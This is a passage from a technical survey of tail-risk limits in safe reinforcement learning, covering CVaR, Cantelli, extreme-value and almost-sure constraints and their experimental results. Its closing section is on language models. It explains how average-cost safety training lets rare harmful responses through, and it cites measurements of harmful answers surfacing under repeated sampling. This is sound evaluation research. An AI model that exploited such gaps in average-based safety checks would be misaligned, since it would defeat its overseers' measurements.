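Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, turn this into a safety limit for a method they call Canary. To keep the probability of exceeding d at or below ε, they set t to d − μ and require the right-hand side to be at most ε. This gives

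μ + σ × √(1/ε − 1) ≤ d

With a tail fraction of 1%, d must therefore be at least 9.95 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.33 for a normal distribution. No weaker condition on the mean and variance alone could guarantee the chance constraint. The left-hand side equals both the highest VaR and the highest CVaR of any distribution with that mean and variance, so a policy that meets the Cantelli limit also meets the VaR and CVaR limits.

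In the two-hazard example, the left-hand side is 19.9 if hazard A remains and 707 if hazard B remains. Both plans fail a limit of 5, although the plan that leaves B easily meets the chance constraint. A limit of 20 would permit only the plan that leaves A, which avoids the larger danger. But that plan's loss never exceeds 10, so the supervisor has to set the limit at about twice the plan's largest possible loss to permit it.

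In return for this caution, the limit is much stricter about rare disasters. If an event with probability x and cost c is the only source of cost, then μ is xc and σ is c × √(x(1 − x)). For a limit of 10 and a tail fraction of 1%:

| Probability of the event | Largest cost under a CVaR limit | Largest cost under a Cantelli limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 32 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 318 |
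| 1 in 10 million | 1,000,000 | 3,180 |

When an event becomes 100 times rarer, the largest loss allowed from it grows 100-fold under the CVaR limit but only about tenfold under the Cantelli limit. Under the Cantelli limit, the largest allowed loss still grows without bound as the event becomes rarer, but that loss multiplied by its probability shrinks toward zero.

### Estimates at strict levels

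Tangri and Calliess designed their method mainly for stability when the tail fraction is small. They measure an estimate's noise by its relative variance, which is its variance divided by the square of the true value. For a batch of N episodes, they prove that this grows in proportion to:

- 1/(pN) for an estimate of the violation probability p
- 1/(εN) for CVaR
- 1/(fN) for the Cantelli limit, where f is the share of episodes with any cost

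With 400 episodes, an estimate of a 2% violation rate has a typical error of about 35% of that rate. For a 0.1% violation rate, the typical error is about 160% of the rate. The noise in a CVaR estimate grows in the same way as ε shrinks. The Cantelli limit uses every episode that has a cost, so its noise doesn't depend on ε. The measured noise followed this pattern in one test environment.

The Cantelli estimate is steady when moderate costs carry information about the tail, but otherwise it misses rare disasters just as the other estimates do. Suppose every episode costs 1, except for 1 in 100,000 that costs 1,000. At a tail fraction of 1%, the true left-hand side of the Cantelli limit is about 32. But a batch of 400 episodes has a 99.6% chance of containing only costs of 1, which would make the estimated variance 0 and the estimated left-hand side 1. The proof excludes such cases by assuming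 a fixed bound on how widely squared costs vary, relative to their average, among episodes with any cost.

Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with four other methods in three simulated environments. One was a four-legged robot with a limited battery, another a robot that had to reach targets while avoiding hazards, and the third a small frozen lake where each visit to an icy tile cost 1. The limit allowed the total cost to exceed a set level in at most 2% of episodes. They trained 30 agents per method, and each cell gives the average violation rate and reward over the second half of training:

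| Method | Battery robot | Navigation | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (PPO) | 69.4%, reward 1,321 | 51.2%, reward 69 | 30.8%, reward 1.00 |
| Chance constraint (CPO) | 3.0%, reward 203 | 6.0%, reward 12.1 | 4.1%, reward 0.96 |
| CVaR limit (CPPO) | 4.8%, reward 48 | 4.5%, reward 7.3 | 35.4%, reward 1.00 |
| CVaR limit (CVaR-CPO) | 3.8%, reward 123 | 1.5%, reward 6.4 | 2.0%, reward 0.93 |
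| Cantelli limit (Canary) | 0.2%, reward 81 | 1.1%, reward 4.0 | 1.6%, reward 0.67 |

Canary was the only method whose average violation rate was below 2% in all three environments. All of its agents met the target in the battery robot environment, and 87% did in each of the other two. But Canary also earned much less. On the frozen lake, for instance, it earned 28% less than the better CVaR method, whose average violation rate was right at the target but which met the target in only 53% of runs.

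With the battery robot and in navigation, most Canary agents met the 2% target, but none satisfied the Cantelli limit itself. The limit was typically about 6.1 standard deviations above the mean with the battery robot and 5.0 in navigation. At those distances, Cantelli's inequality allows violation rates of up to 2.6% and 3.8%. Under a normal distribution, the rates would be roughly 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million, about two million and 30,000 times lower than the actual rates.

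In one cell of the table, CPPO agents on the frozen lake broke the limit more often than agents trained without one (35.4% of episodes compared with 30.8%). Both groups earned the same reward, so the limit most likely had little influence on what the CPPO agents learned. The main results don't include the size of the excess cost for any method, so they can't show whether any limit made the worst episodes worse.

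### Extrapolating from large costs

Extreme value theory uses merely large costs, which are fairly common, to estimate the size of enormous ones. An analyst picks a high threshold u, collects the episodes whose cost exceeds it and records the excess, Z − u. For many continuous distributions, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem proves that the distribution of this excess approaches a single family as the threshold rises, the generalized Pareto distribution:

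P(Z − u > y, given Z > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ is a scale parameter, not the standard deviation, and the shape parameter ξ sets how quickly the tail declines. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and each equal increase in y cuts the probability by the same factor. If ξ is positive, the tail declines more slowly, and if it is negative, there is a largest possible cost. Once the analyst has fitted σ and ξ to the excesses, the formula gives the cost at any smaller probability, including costs too rare to have appeared in the data.

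Suppose 10% of episodes cost more than 10, and the fitted scale is 5:

| Fitted shape ξ | Cost exceeded in 1 of 1,000 episodes | Cost exceeded in 1 of 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 56 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 143 |
| 0.4 | 76 | 495 |

The shape parameter matters more the further the analyst extrapolates, and it is hard to estimate. With 20 excesses and a true shape of 0.2, the usual estimate has a standard error of about 0.27, so every shape in the table lies within one standard error of the true value.

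Raising the threshold makes the generalized Pareto formula more accurate but leaves fewer excesses to fit it to. If the threshold is too low, the formula may not fit the data.

Extrapolation also assumes that the most extreme costs follow the same pattern as the less extreme ones, which is false when the worst outcomes have a separate cause. If a team guards against neither hazard, 100 past periods will contain about four losses of 10 and probably no loss of 1,000. The losses of 10 give no sign that another hazard exists. The theorem doesn't apply here either, since the losses take only a few fixed values. An optimizer could make this problem worse by choosing policies with harmless-looking moderate costs and a rare failure of another kind.

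### A stricter level that did not help

*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents EVAC, a method that builds the generalized Pareto formula into an agent's estimated distribution of future reward. EVAC fits the formula to the worst 4% of that distribution, then chooses actions that improve CVaR over the worst 5%. The paper tests it on simulated robots that have a 5% chance of a large penalty at each step when their speed or tilt is above a threshold. It compares EVAC with three existing methods that also optimize CVaR but estimate the tail without the formula.

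With a running robot, the EVAC agents were above the speed threshold 2.9% of the time, compared with 17% to 41% for the other methods. Somavaji NS and colleagues then repeated the test with CVaR over the worst 1%:

| Method | Time above the threshold, worst 5% | Time above the threshold, worst 1% | Average overshoot, worst 5% | Average overshoot, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAC-DDPG | 16.6% | 47.1% | 0.32 | 0.97 |
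| RAAC-TD3 | 41.3% | 30.5% | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| D-SAC | 27.4% | 35.7% | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| EVAC | 2.9% | 1.0% | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Training with a stricter objective didn't reliably make the existing methods safer. Two of the three spent more time above the threshold, and one of them tripled its average overshoot. This is plausibly because the stricter objective relies on a part of the distribution that these methods estimate badly. But the results vary widely between the few agents trained per method, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

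EVAC was also sensitive to how much of the tail the formula covered. The agents spent 2.9% of the time above the speed threshold when it covered the worst 4% of the estimated distribution, and 35% when it covered the worst 10%, although their reported CVaR was better at 10%.

The walking robot results come closest to showing rarer but worse failures. EVAC exceeded the tilt threshold only 3.0% of the time, compared with 15% to 20% for the other methods, but its average overshoot was 0.41 instead of about 0.2. Multiplying the two figures suggests that EVAC's total excess was still at least 60% lower. All four methods optimized CVaR, so the comparison can't show whether optimizing CVaR increased the overshoot.

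The penalties in this experiment weren't very rare either. A robot that stays above the threshold for 100 steps has a 99.4% chance of at least one penalty. The results show that better tail estimates can help with dangers that an agent encounters often, but they provide little evidence about events that occur once in thousands of episodes.

### Extreme values under a cost limit

Somavaji NS and colleagues optimized CVaR as a goal. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the same theory to a limit on costs in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They fitted the generalized Pareto formula to costs above the average and used it to estimate how far a chosen quantile lies above the average. They then required the average plus that distance to stay within the limit. The distance acts as a safety margin that grows when the tail gets heavier.

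Gao and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated driving and movement tasks with a cost limit of 25, training six agents per task. Their agents' average cost stayed within the limit after early training. WCSAC exceeded the limit in two tasks, and a standard method based on expected cost exceeded it in one. On a score that divides reward by the violation rate, their method came first in seven tasks and a close second in the other.

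The claim of zero violations concerns average cost. The learning curves show whether the average stayed below 25, and the main theorem guarantees that it does under its assumptions. Neither rules out individual episodes with far higher costs. The combined score includes how often episodes exceeded the limit but not by how much.

Two features of the method weaken its link to extreme value theory. First, it uses the average cost as its threshold, which close to half of all costs exceed in many distributions, whereas the theorem describes what happens as the threshold becomes very high. Second, it reuses old episodes to get more data, and multiplies each cost by how much more likely the current policy is to take the same action. This works for estimating an average but distorts the tail. For example, an old cost of 50 becomes 100 if the action is now twice as likely, even though no episode had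 a cost of 100.

Gao and colleagues found that the method still worked when they fitted the formula to only 10 or 20 samples. With so few samples, the estimated quantile probably acts more as a safety margin than as an accurate forecast of rare costs. A margin can be useful even if the estimate is poor, but the size of the worst costs then remains unknown.

### Hedging against rare jumps

The strictest test concerns the worst 0.1% of outcomes. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) trained a neural network to offset the risk of selling a stock option by trading the stock each day. The stock starts at 100, and the option's seller must pay any amount by which it exceeds 140 after 63 trading days. The seller usually owes nothing, but the simulated stock occasionally jumps, typically by about half.

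Both versions of the agent minimized CVaR over the worst 0.1% of losses. One used the plain average of the worst simulated losses, and the other used the generalized Pareto formula whenever a test found a threshold at which the formula fitted acceptably. Pérez Mendoza and Godin first checked the second version on a simple problem whose best answer is known to be (2, −1). It reached (1.99, −0.99), and the version using the plain average followed a similar path.

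They then measured the hedging losses in two samples. The first had 100,000 ordinary simulations. For the second, they kept running simulations until they had 3,000 in which the option's payout was among the largest 0.1%, which takes about three million runs.

| Loss | Ordinary sample, plain CVaR | Ordinary sample, extreme value theory | Extreme sample, plain CVaR | Extreme sample, extreme value theory |
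|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Exceeded in 5% of cases | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The two agents perform almost identically in the ordinary sample, where even the largest of 100,000 losses differs by less than 3%. In the extreme sample, extreme value theory reduces the average loss by 43% and the largest by 26%. A tester with only the ordinary sample would have concluded that the choice of method made no difference. The advantage appeared with both 50,000 and 400,000 training simulations.

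Unlike most of these experiments, this one reports the size of losses well beyond the cutoff. It shows that one way of estimating CVaR leads to smaller extreme losses than another. But it doesn't include an agent trained without a tail objective, so we can't tell whether either agent's worst losses exceed those of an agent that ignored the tail. The simulated stock also has only one kind of jump, with sizes drawn from a single smooth distribution, which makes extrapolation easier than it would be with a set of unrelated hazards.

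The fitting method also can't produce a shape parameter of 0.5 or more, however heavy the true tail is. If the true value were 0.7, the method would underestimate losses at very small probabilities, and more data wouldn't correct the error.

### Direct evidence of displacement

For a direct test of displacement, the main results of these experiments offer the following:

| Experiment | Tail fraction | Size of costs beyond the cutoff | Agent without a limit or tail objective |
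|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg and colleagues | 5% and 1% | Yes | Yes |
| Jung and colleagues | 10% and 20% | No | No |
| Somavaji NS and colleagues | 5% and 1% | Average overshoot only | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Varies | No | No |
| Tangri and Calliess | 2% | No | Yes |
| Pérez Mendoza and Godin | 0.1% | Yes | No |

Only Greenberg and colleagues provide both. Their agents minimized CVaR instead of obeying a limit, and where the standard method did worse than the risk-neutral agent, it had failed to learn. The simulated buyer studied by Chow and colleagues also allows the comparison, but the chance-constrained agent with the higher CVaR hadn't found a good policy. These benchmarks therefore contain no clear case of an agent pushing harm into the unmeasured tail.

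These experiments are also unlikely to reveal whether a limit pushes harm into the unmeasured tail. In the tasks of Jung and colleagues and of Gao and colleagues, each unsafe step or contact typically adds 1 to the cost and an episode has at most 1,000 steps, so no single event is catastrophic. The agents also ignore cost unless a limit is imposed. Without that constraint, Tangri and Calliess's agents exceeded the cost limit in 31% to 69% of episodes, so there was little existing protection for a limit to remove.

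A better test would resemble the warehouse robot case, where a limit on minor failures takes time away from preventing severe ones. Researchers would train the robot with and without the limit, then compare how often the severe failure occurs and how much harm it does. Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10% takes roughly a million episodes per policy. A simulator that produces dangerous conditions more often could reduce that number if researchers already know which conditions are dangerous.

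## Limits that give more weight to the worst outcomes

A VaR limit sets no maximum on the cost of a rare event. A CVaR limit does, but that maximum doubles each time the event's probability halves. Researchers have proposed several stricter limits on the worst outcomes. The simplest uses a smaller tail fraction, such as a rule that cost may exceed 100 in at most 0.1% of cases. This rule stops the team with two hazards from leaving hazard B unguarded, but it still misses rarer events. If B struck in 0.05% of cases and cost 10,000, leaving it unguarded would have the same expected cost of 5 and would satisfy the rule.

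The stricter rule also has to replace the old one. If both applied, so that cost could exceed 5 in at most 1% of cases and 100 in at most 0.1%, the team would have no acceptable plan. For the same reason, every limit discussed below that rules out leaving B unguarded also has to replace the old rule.

### CVaR at several levels

Burzoni, Munari and Wang (2020), in *Adjusted Expected Shortfall*, proposed limiting CVaR at many tail fractions at once. A supervisor sets an allowance g(ε) for each tail fraction ε, which may be larger for smaller fractions, and calculates

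Adjusted CVaR(Z) = max over ε of { CVaR(Z) at ε − g(ε) }

If the result is 0 or less, CVaR is within its allowance at every tail fraction. In one of the paper's examples, two normally distributed losses both have a CVaR of 1.33 over the worst 1%. The first has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.125, and the second has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Over the worst 0.25%, CVaR is 1.39 for the first loss and 1.55 for the second. With an extra allowance of 0.1 at the 0.25% level, the first loss still needs capital of 1.33, while the second needs 1.45.

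A supervisor could match the levels to kinds of incident. For cyber risk, Burzoni and colleagues suggest treating a server failure as the 1-in-100 event, theft of customers' profiles as the 1-in-1,000 event, and theft of credit card details as the rarest of the three.

Suppose CVaR may be at most 10 over the worst 1% of outcomes and at most 20 over the worst 0.1%. In the two-hazard example, guarding against B meets both limits, because CVaR is 10 at both levels. Guarding against A fails both, with CVaRs of 500 and 1,000. The 0.1% limit matters more for rarer events. It lowers the largest allowed loss from an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 from 10,000 to 2,000. For events with probabilities below 0.1%, however, the largest allowed loss still grows in proportion to rarity.

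The last level also determines whether traders can get around the limit. Herdegen and Khan (2022) proved in *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage for convex risk measures* that every adjusted CVaR with a last level fails in at least one market without ordinary arbitrage. Moving the last level from 1% to 0.1% raises the price at which the limit can fail from 100 times the probability of the insured states to 1,000 times that probability.

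Adding levels may tighten a limit very little in calm periods. Burzoni and colleagues compared CVaR over the worst 5% with an adjusted version that added a level at 1%, using daily returns on two American stock indexes from 1999 to mid-2020. The two measures were about equal most of the time, but the adjusted one was clearly higher in 2000, 2008 and early 2020. They estimated both with a GARCH model whose tail shape stays fixed, so the gap between the 5% and 1% CVaRs grows with volatility while the allowance for that gap stays the same. The higher values therefore don't show that the extra level detected a fatter tail.

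Adjusted CVaR is convex but usually not subadditive, so a firm can lower its total requirement by splitting itself up. If it divides a position into ten equal parts, each part gets the full allowance, and together they have ten times the original. Burzoni and colleagues prove that if the allowance is zero at the first level, splitting can weaken the extra levels but can't bring the total requirement below ordinary CVaR at that first level. *Risk measures based on target risk profiles* (2024) extends the method to other families of risk measures and identifies when the resulting measures are subadditive and positively homogeneous.

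### Removing the last level

Herdegen and Khan also propose a measure with an allowance at every tail fraction, however small. They call it Loss Sensitive Expected Shortfall (LSES):

LSES(Z) = max over ε of { CVaR(Z) at ε − b × (1/ε − 1) }

A smaller b makes the measure stricter. The calculation finds the most demanding tail fraction for each distribution. For continuous losses, the result is a weighted average of VaR and CVaR at that fraction. The measure is therefore no harder to compute than CVaR.

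When b is 0.1, LSES is 7.6 if the team leaves hazard A unguarded and 980 if it leaves B unguarded, so an LSES limit of 10 makes the team guard against B.

Herdegen and Khan prove that, in every market with finitely many assets and no ordinary arbitrage, an LSES limit stops traders from scaling up a bet indefinitely. For example, an ordinary CVaR limit over the worst 1% allows unlimited sales of the crash claim that sells for 150 and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of paying out 100,000. An LSES limit of 10, again with b at 0.1, lets the trader sell only about a tenth of one claim, for a gain of about 15.

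But LSES is no stricter than CVaR about a rare event when costs can't be negative. If an event with probability x is the only source of cost, an LSES limit of d allows it to cost up to d + b(1/x − 1). For a 1 in 100,000 event, that is about 10,000, the same as under the CVaR limit of 10. In effect, b limits how much a very rare event can add to expected cost, however large its cost is.

LSES also fails in the idealized market of Armstrong and Brigo's theorem, where the price of protection per unit of probability grows without bound. A trader there can sell claims that pay out in ever rarer states, keeping the expected payout at b. These claims always satisfy the limit, and the income from them has no upper bound.

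### Penalties that grow faster than the cost

Another approach gives each extra unit of cost a larger penalty than the one before. A supervisor can limit the average penalty:

E[max(Z, 0)^γ] ≤ m, with γ above 1

This is equivalent to setting a minimum on the expected value of a concave utility function that ignores gains. If γ is 2, the limit applies to expected squared cost. In the two-hazard example, the expected squared cost is 0.04 × 10² = 4 if the team guards against B, and 0.005 × 1,000² = 5,000 if it guards against A. Any limit between these values makes the team guard against B.

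If a limit caps the expected squared loss at m, an event with probability x can cause a loss of at most the square root of m/x. When an event becomes 100 times rarer, the largest allowed loss grows only tenfold, as under the Cantelli limit. The limit can still shift harm to rarer, larger losses. Suppose a designer sets m at 50, and a company must choose between a 1% chance of losing 100 and a 1-in-100-million chance of losing 50,000. The expected squared loss is 100 for the first option and 25 for the second, so the company must take the second and risk a much larger loss. But its expected loss falls from 1 to 0.0005, which most people would probably consider a good exchange.

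Squared costs also change what a learning agent does after an accident. Once costs pass the cutoff, a certain further cost of 10 and a 1% chance of a further 1,000 are equally bad under a CVaR limit. If an agent with a squared-cost penalty faces the same choice after incurring a cost of 10, its expected squared total is 400 with the certain cost and 10,300 with the gamble. The agent therefore strongly prefers the certain cost, and it becomes more cautious as harm accumulates.

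The disadvantage is that small costs barely count toward the limit. A cost of 0.1 in every episode adds only 0.01 to expected squared cost. A designer who also wants to prevent frequent minor harm needs a separate limit on expected cost.

### When a concave limit restrains a trader

Armstrong and Brigo analyzed this kind of limit for a trader with limited liability, who values gains but doesn't care about the size of losses. They assumed that no finite budget lets the trader reach the highest possible utility, since otherwise no risk limit would matter. Under that assumption, they proved that the limit restrains the trader if and only if

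E[ξ^(γ/(γ − 1))]

is finite, where ξ is the price of protection per unit of probability.

For squared costs, the condition is that E[ξ²] is finite. The trader earns money by promising to pay Z in bad states, and those promises sell for E[ξZ]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this price is at most √(E[ξ²] × E[Z²]). A limit on expected squared cost therefore caps the trader's income even if ξ is enormous in some very rare states, whereas a limit on average loss does not.

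Armstrong and Brigo show that the condition holds in the Black–Scholes model for every γ above 1, and conclude that even a modestly concave utility function is enough. How much the trader can raise still depends heavily on γ. With m at 1, an interest rate of zero and a market price of risk of 0.4, their formula gives:

| Exponent γ | Most the trader can raise, one-year horizon | Most the trader can raise, ten-year horizon |
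|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.08 | 2.23 |
| 1.1 | 2.23 | 2,981 |
| 1.01 | 2,981 | 5.5 × 10³⁴ |

An exponent of 1.01 restrains the trader in theory but barely does so in practice.

A trader with S-shaped utility is hurt somewhat by losses, so the bounds for a trader with limited liability also apply. For such traders, Armstrong and Brigo prove that if the expected utility of a series of plans grows without bound, so does its average penalty. These results assume a market in which people can trade a claim on every state.

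Herdegen and Khan find a weaker requirement for markets with finitely many assets. A limit on an average penalty, which losses raise and gains lower, prevents unlimited scaling if the penalty per unit of loss grows without bound as losses get larger, or if the credit per unit of gain shrinks to zero as gains get larger. In these markets, it is therefore enough to count losses in proportion to their size and ignore gains, as Basak and Shapiro's limit on expected losses does.

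### Comparing with a reference distribution

A supervisor can instead limit the probability of exceeding every cost level. Let L be the cost under some acceptable reference plan. Cost Z meets the limit if

P(Z > z) ≤ P(L > z) for every z

Burzoni and colleagues describe Loss VaR, a measure introduced by Bignozzi and others in 2020. It gives the capital needed to meet a first-order stochastic dominance condition at every loss level from zero upward.

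Second-order dominance is less demanding, requiring only that Z's CVaR be no higher than L's at every tail fraction or, equivalently, that every risk-averse agent find Z at least as good as L. Suppose the reference plan has a 4% chance of losing 10. A plan with a 5% chance of losing 5 fails the first-order test because its chance of a loss is higher, but passes the second-order test.

How strictly either limit restricts rare disasters depends on the reference. If L never exceeds 100, no permitted plan can have a loss above 100, however small the probability. If L has a long tail, a permitted plan can have one too.

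The choice of reference also determines which kind of harm the limit prevents. If the reference is what the same optimizer would do without a limit, the first-order test rules out displaced harm by definition. The team that minimizes expected cost would guard against B, so its reference never costs more than 10, and switching to guard against A would fail the test. But the team that cares only about its budget would guard against nothing, so its reference includes both hazards, and leaving both in place would pass. To prevent tolerated harm, the supervisor has to use a careful agent's costs as the reference.

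Dominance can be impossible to achieve if it covers gains as well as losses. Basak and Shapiro's unrestricted investor already has the best plan the budget allows. A different distribution that dominated it would have higher expected utility, so the investor could not afford it. Loss VaR avoids this problem because it covers only losses, so the investor can give up gains to pay for protection.

### Limits that allow no exceptions

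The strictest limit requires cost to stay at or below d with probability 1. A worst-case limit also covers outcomes that are considered possible but have zero probability. The two limits are the same in the two-hazard example, where a limit of 10 permits only guarding against B and a limit of 5 permits neither plan.

The following figures compare the largest cost each limit allows from a single event if nothing else has a cost. In the reference distribution, the probability that the cost exceeds z is 1/z² for 1 ≤ z < 100, and the cost never exceeds 100.

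| Limit | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR ≤ 10, worst 1% | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The same, plus CVaR ≤ 20, worst 0.1% | 10 | 20 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| LSES ≤ 10, with b = 0.1 | 20 | 110 | 10,010 | 1,000,010 |
| Expected squared cost ≤ 1 | 10 | 32 | 316 | 3,162 |
| First-order dominance | 10 | 32 | 100 | 100 |
| Worst case ≤ 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

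A worst-case limit can't distinguish between plans if the same worst disaster is possible under all of them. Suppose a third hazard has a 1-in-10-million chance of costing 1,000 whatever the team does. Both plans then have a largest possible cost of 1,000, so a worst-case limit must accept both or reject both. Expected squared cost rises by 0.1 for each plan and still separates them clearly. Herdegen and colleagues describe a similar problem in finance. They argue that ensuring that banks and insurers never become insolvent would be so expensive that customers would face very high fees and premiums or very low interest rates.

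### Learning to stay within a budget

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) applies an almost-sure limit to reinforcement learning by treating the limit as a budget and adding the amount remaining to the state the agent observes. The agent earns its ordinary reward while some budget remains and receives an infinite penalty after an overrun. Sootla and colleagues prove that if the best policy in this modified task avoids the infinite penalty, it is also the best policy that never exceeds the budget.

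Computers can't train an agent with an infinite penalty, so the method uses a finite penalty n for each step after the budget is overspent. The agent may then accept a small chance of failure. With n at 200, a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing on the last step lowers the expected score by only about 0.002, so the agent would take that risk for any larger gain in reward. The penalty also doesn't depend on the size of the overrun. As with a chance constraint, an agent that has already overspent therefore has no reason to be careful.

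Sootla and colleagues tested the method on simulated pendulums, a robot arm and wheeled robots, with five training runs per method and usually 100 test episodes per run. In the pendulum swing-up task, no agent trained with *Sauté RL* versions of three standard algorithms exceeded the budget, but agents trained with methods that limit expected cost did in some episodes. The paper describes the policies as safe with probability 1, but 500 episodes without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%.

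In the harder navigation tasks, a few episodes still exceeded the budget. Most episodes earned about as much reward as under an expected-cost limit, but a few in which the agent prioritized safety lowered the average. The paper also tested a CVaR limit over the worst 1% as an approximation to an almost-sure limit. The CVaR limit failed with the robot arm and did fairly well in navigation, though with a significant number of overruns.

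In one of the pendulum tasks, raising the penalty, n, from 0 to 100 reduced the number of overruns, but raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 produced more, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. The method also does nothing to prevent overruns during training.

### When no policy is safe enough

Sootla and colleagues kept the unsafe areas in fixed positions because random layouts might have made some tasks unsolvable. A deployed robot can't rely on its surroundings being arranged this way. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent may be safe now but unable to remain so. For example, a car may still be on the road when it is too late to brake. An agent that learns without a model of its environment doesn't know in advance which states will leave it unable to stay safe.

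*FAITH* (2026), a method for robots and other complex systems, divides starting states into those from which some policy can stay safe and those from which none can. In the first group, the agent maximizes reward subject to safety. The method measures each state's harm by its severity and scores a policy by the peak harm along its path, so it can compare policies even when all of them break the limit. In the second group, the agent's goal is to keep that peak as low as possible.

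A limit that must hold in every state is also hard to compute, because it imposes infinitely many conditions when states are continuous. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore combines the conditions over time into one function of the starting state, but this still leaves a condition for every possible starting state.

Learning a policy that fully meets its limit also takes more data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, 2026) compares learning a policy that slightly violates an expected-cost limit with learning one that doesn't violate it. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the second needs about (H/ζ)² times as many episodes, where H is the number of steps per episode and ζ measures how much room the limit leaves for acceptable policies. If ζ is a tenth of H, the agent needs about 100 times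 as many episodes. An almost-sure limit usually leaves less room than a limit on expected cost.

Some researchers therefore accept a small probability of failure. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers humanoid and flying robots, considers requiring a robot to stay within a safe set for a whole episode with probability 1 − δ. This is another chance constraint, so it doesn't limit how bad the remaining failures can be.

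### Relying on the least certain part of the model

The far tail is the hardest part of a distribution to estimate, which is the main objection to all these limits. Armstrong and Brigo cite earlier arguments that supervisors can check CVaR much less reliably than VaR. Limits that depend on outcomes further into the tail make this problem worse.

Squaring costs also magnifies errors. If hazard B is missing from the team's records, leaving it in place has an estimated expected squared cost of 0, so the team makes the same mistake as under estimated CVaR. If B struck once in 100 periods, the estimate would be 10,000, twice the true value. Expected squared cost can also be infinite when the tail is very heavy. For costs that follow a generalized Pareto distribution, this happens when the shape parameter is 0.5 or more, although the average is finite for any shape below 1. A limit on expected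 squared cost would reject every plan with a tail that heavy.

One reply is to set limits only as far into the tail as the data allow. Burzoni and colleagues suggest that the number of levels could depend on the sample size and how often tail events occur in the sample. This makes each level more reliable, but losses can again grow beyond the last level.

Beyond that level, a designer can sometimes use a physical bound instead of an estimate. A cap on a robot's speed limits the force of any collision, however likely the collision is. Such bounds protect only against dangers that someone has thought of. Herdegen and Khan leave open how to choose portfolios under their measures when the probabilities are uncertain.

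VaR avoids this uncertainty only by ignoring the far tail, which an optimizer can exploit. An optimizer can also exploit a stricter limit by choosing plans whose tail the model underestimates, but new tests, stress scenarios and better models can expose some of these plans. The same methods can't correct a VaR limit in this way, because a plan with a ruinous loss beyond the cutoff meets that limit even when the supervisor knows the exact probabilities.

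## Rare harmful outputs of language models

Popular language models answer so many prompts that very rare failures happen every day. If 1 response in a million is harmful and a model answers a billion prompts a day, it produces about 1,000 harmful responses daily. Yet most research on safety limits for language models builds on a method that caps only the average harm. In 2026, researchers proposed methods that target the tail but tested them on outcomes far more common than 1 in a million.

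### A limit on average harm

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

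One score has to cover both helpfulness and harm, which often conflict. *Safe RLHF* (2023) separates them. Annotators compare responses once for helpfulness and once for harm. The first set of comparisons trains a reward model r, and the second trains a cost model c, which gives unsafe responses positive scores and safe ones negative scores. With x for the prompt and y for the response, training then solves:

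maximize E[r(x, y)] − β × (drift from the starting model)

subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

As in other constrained reinforcement learning, the algorithm penalizes cost with a weight λ and adjusts λ until the limit holds. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the dataset behind many of these cost models, applied the method to a model with 7 billion parameters. On prompts written to provoke harmful responses, the costs shifted toward lower values. This shift describes most of the responses but not those that occur once in 100,000.

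*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit on the average cost. The 2025 paper adds a test on new data, which the model passes only if an upper confidence bound on that average is low enough. The test accounts for uncertainty in the estimate, but the limit is still on the average.

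Safe responses have negative costs, so they can also offset harmful ones in the average, as Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. Suppose the average cost must be no higher than −10. If 93% of responses score −12 and 7% score 16, the average is −10.04 and the model passes. If the ordinary responses improve to −14, the other 7% can score as high as 43 and the model will still pass. The limit therefore allows more harm in the rare responses as the ordinary ones get safer.

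### What one response per prompt leaves out

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt a thousand times and give a harmful answer once. Safety tests usually take only one or a few responses to each prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tests miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the safety training, and had an automated judge grade the answers. They first took the answer each model gives when it always picks the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 answers per request.

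| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

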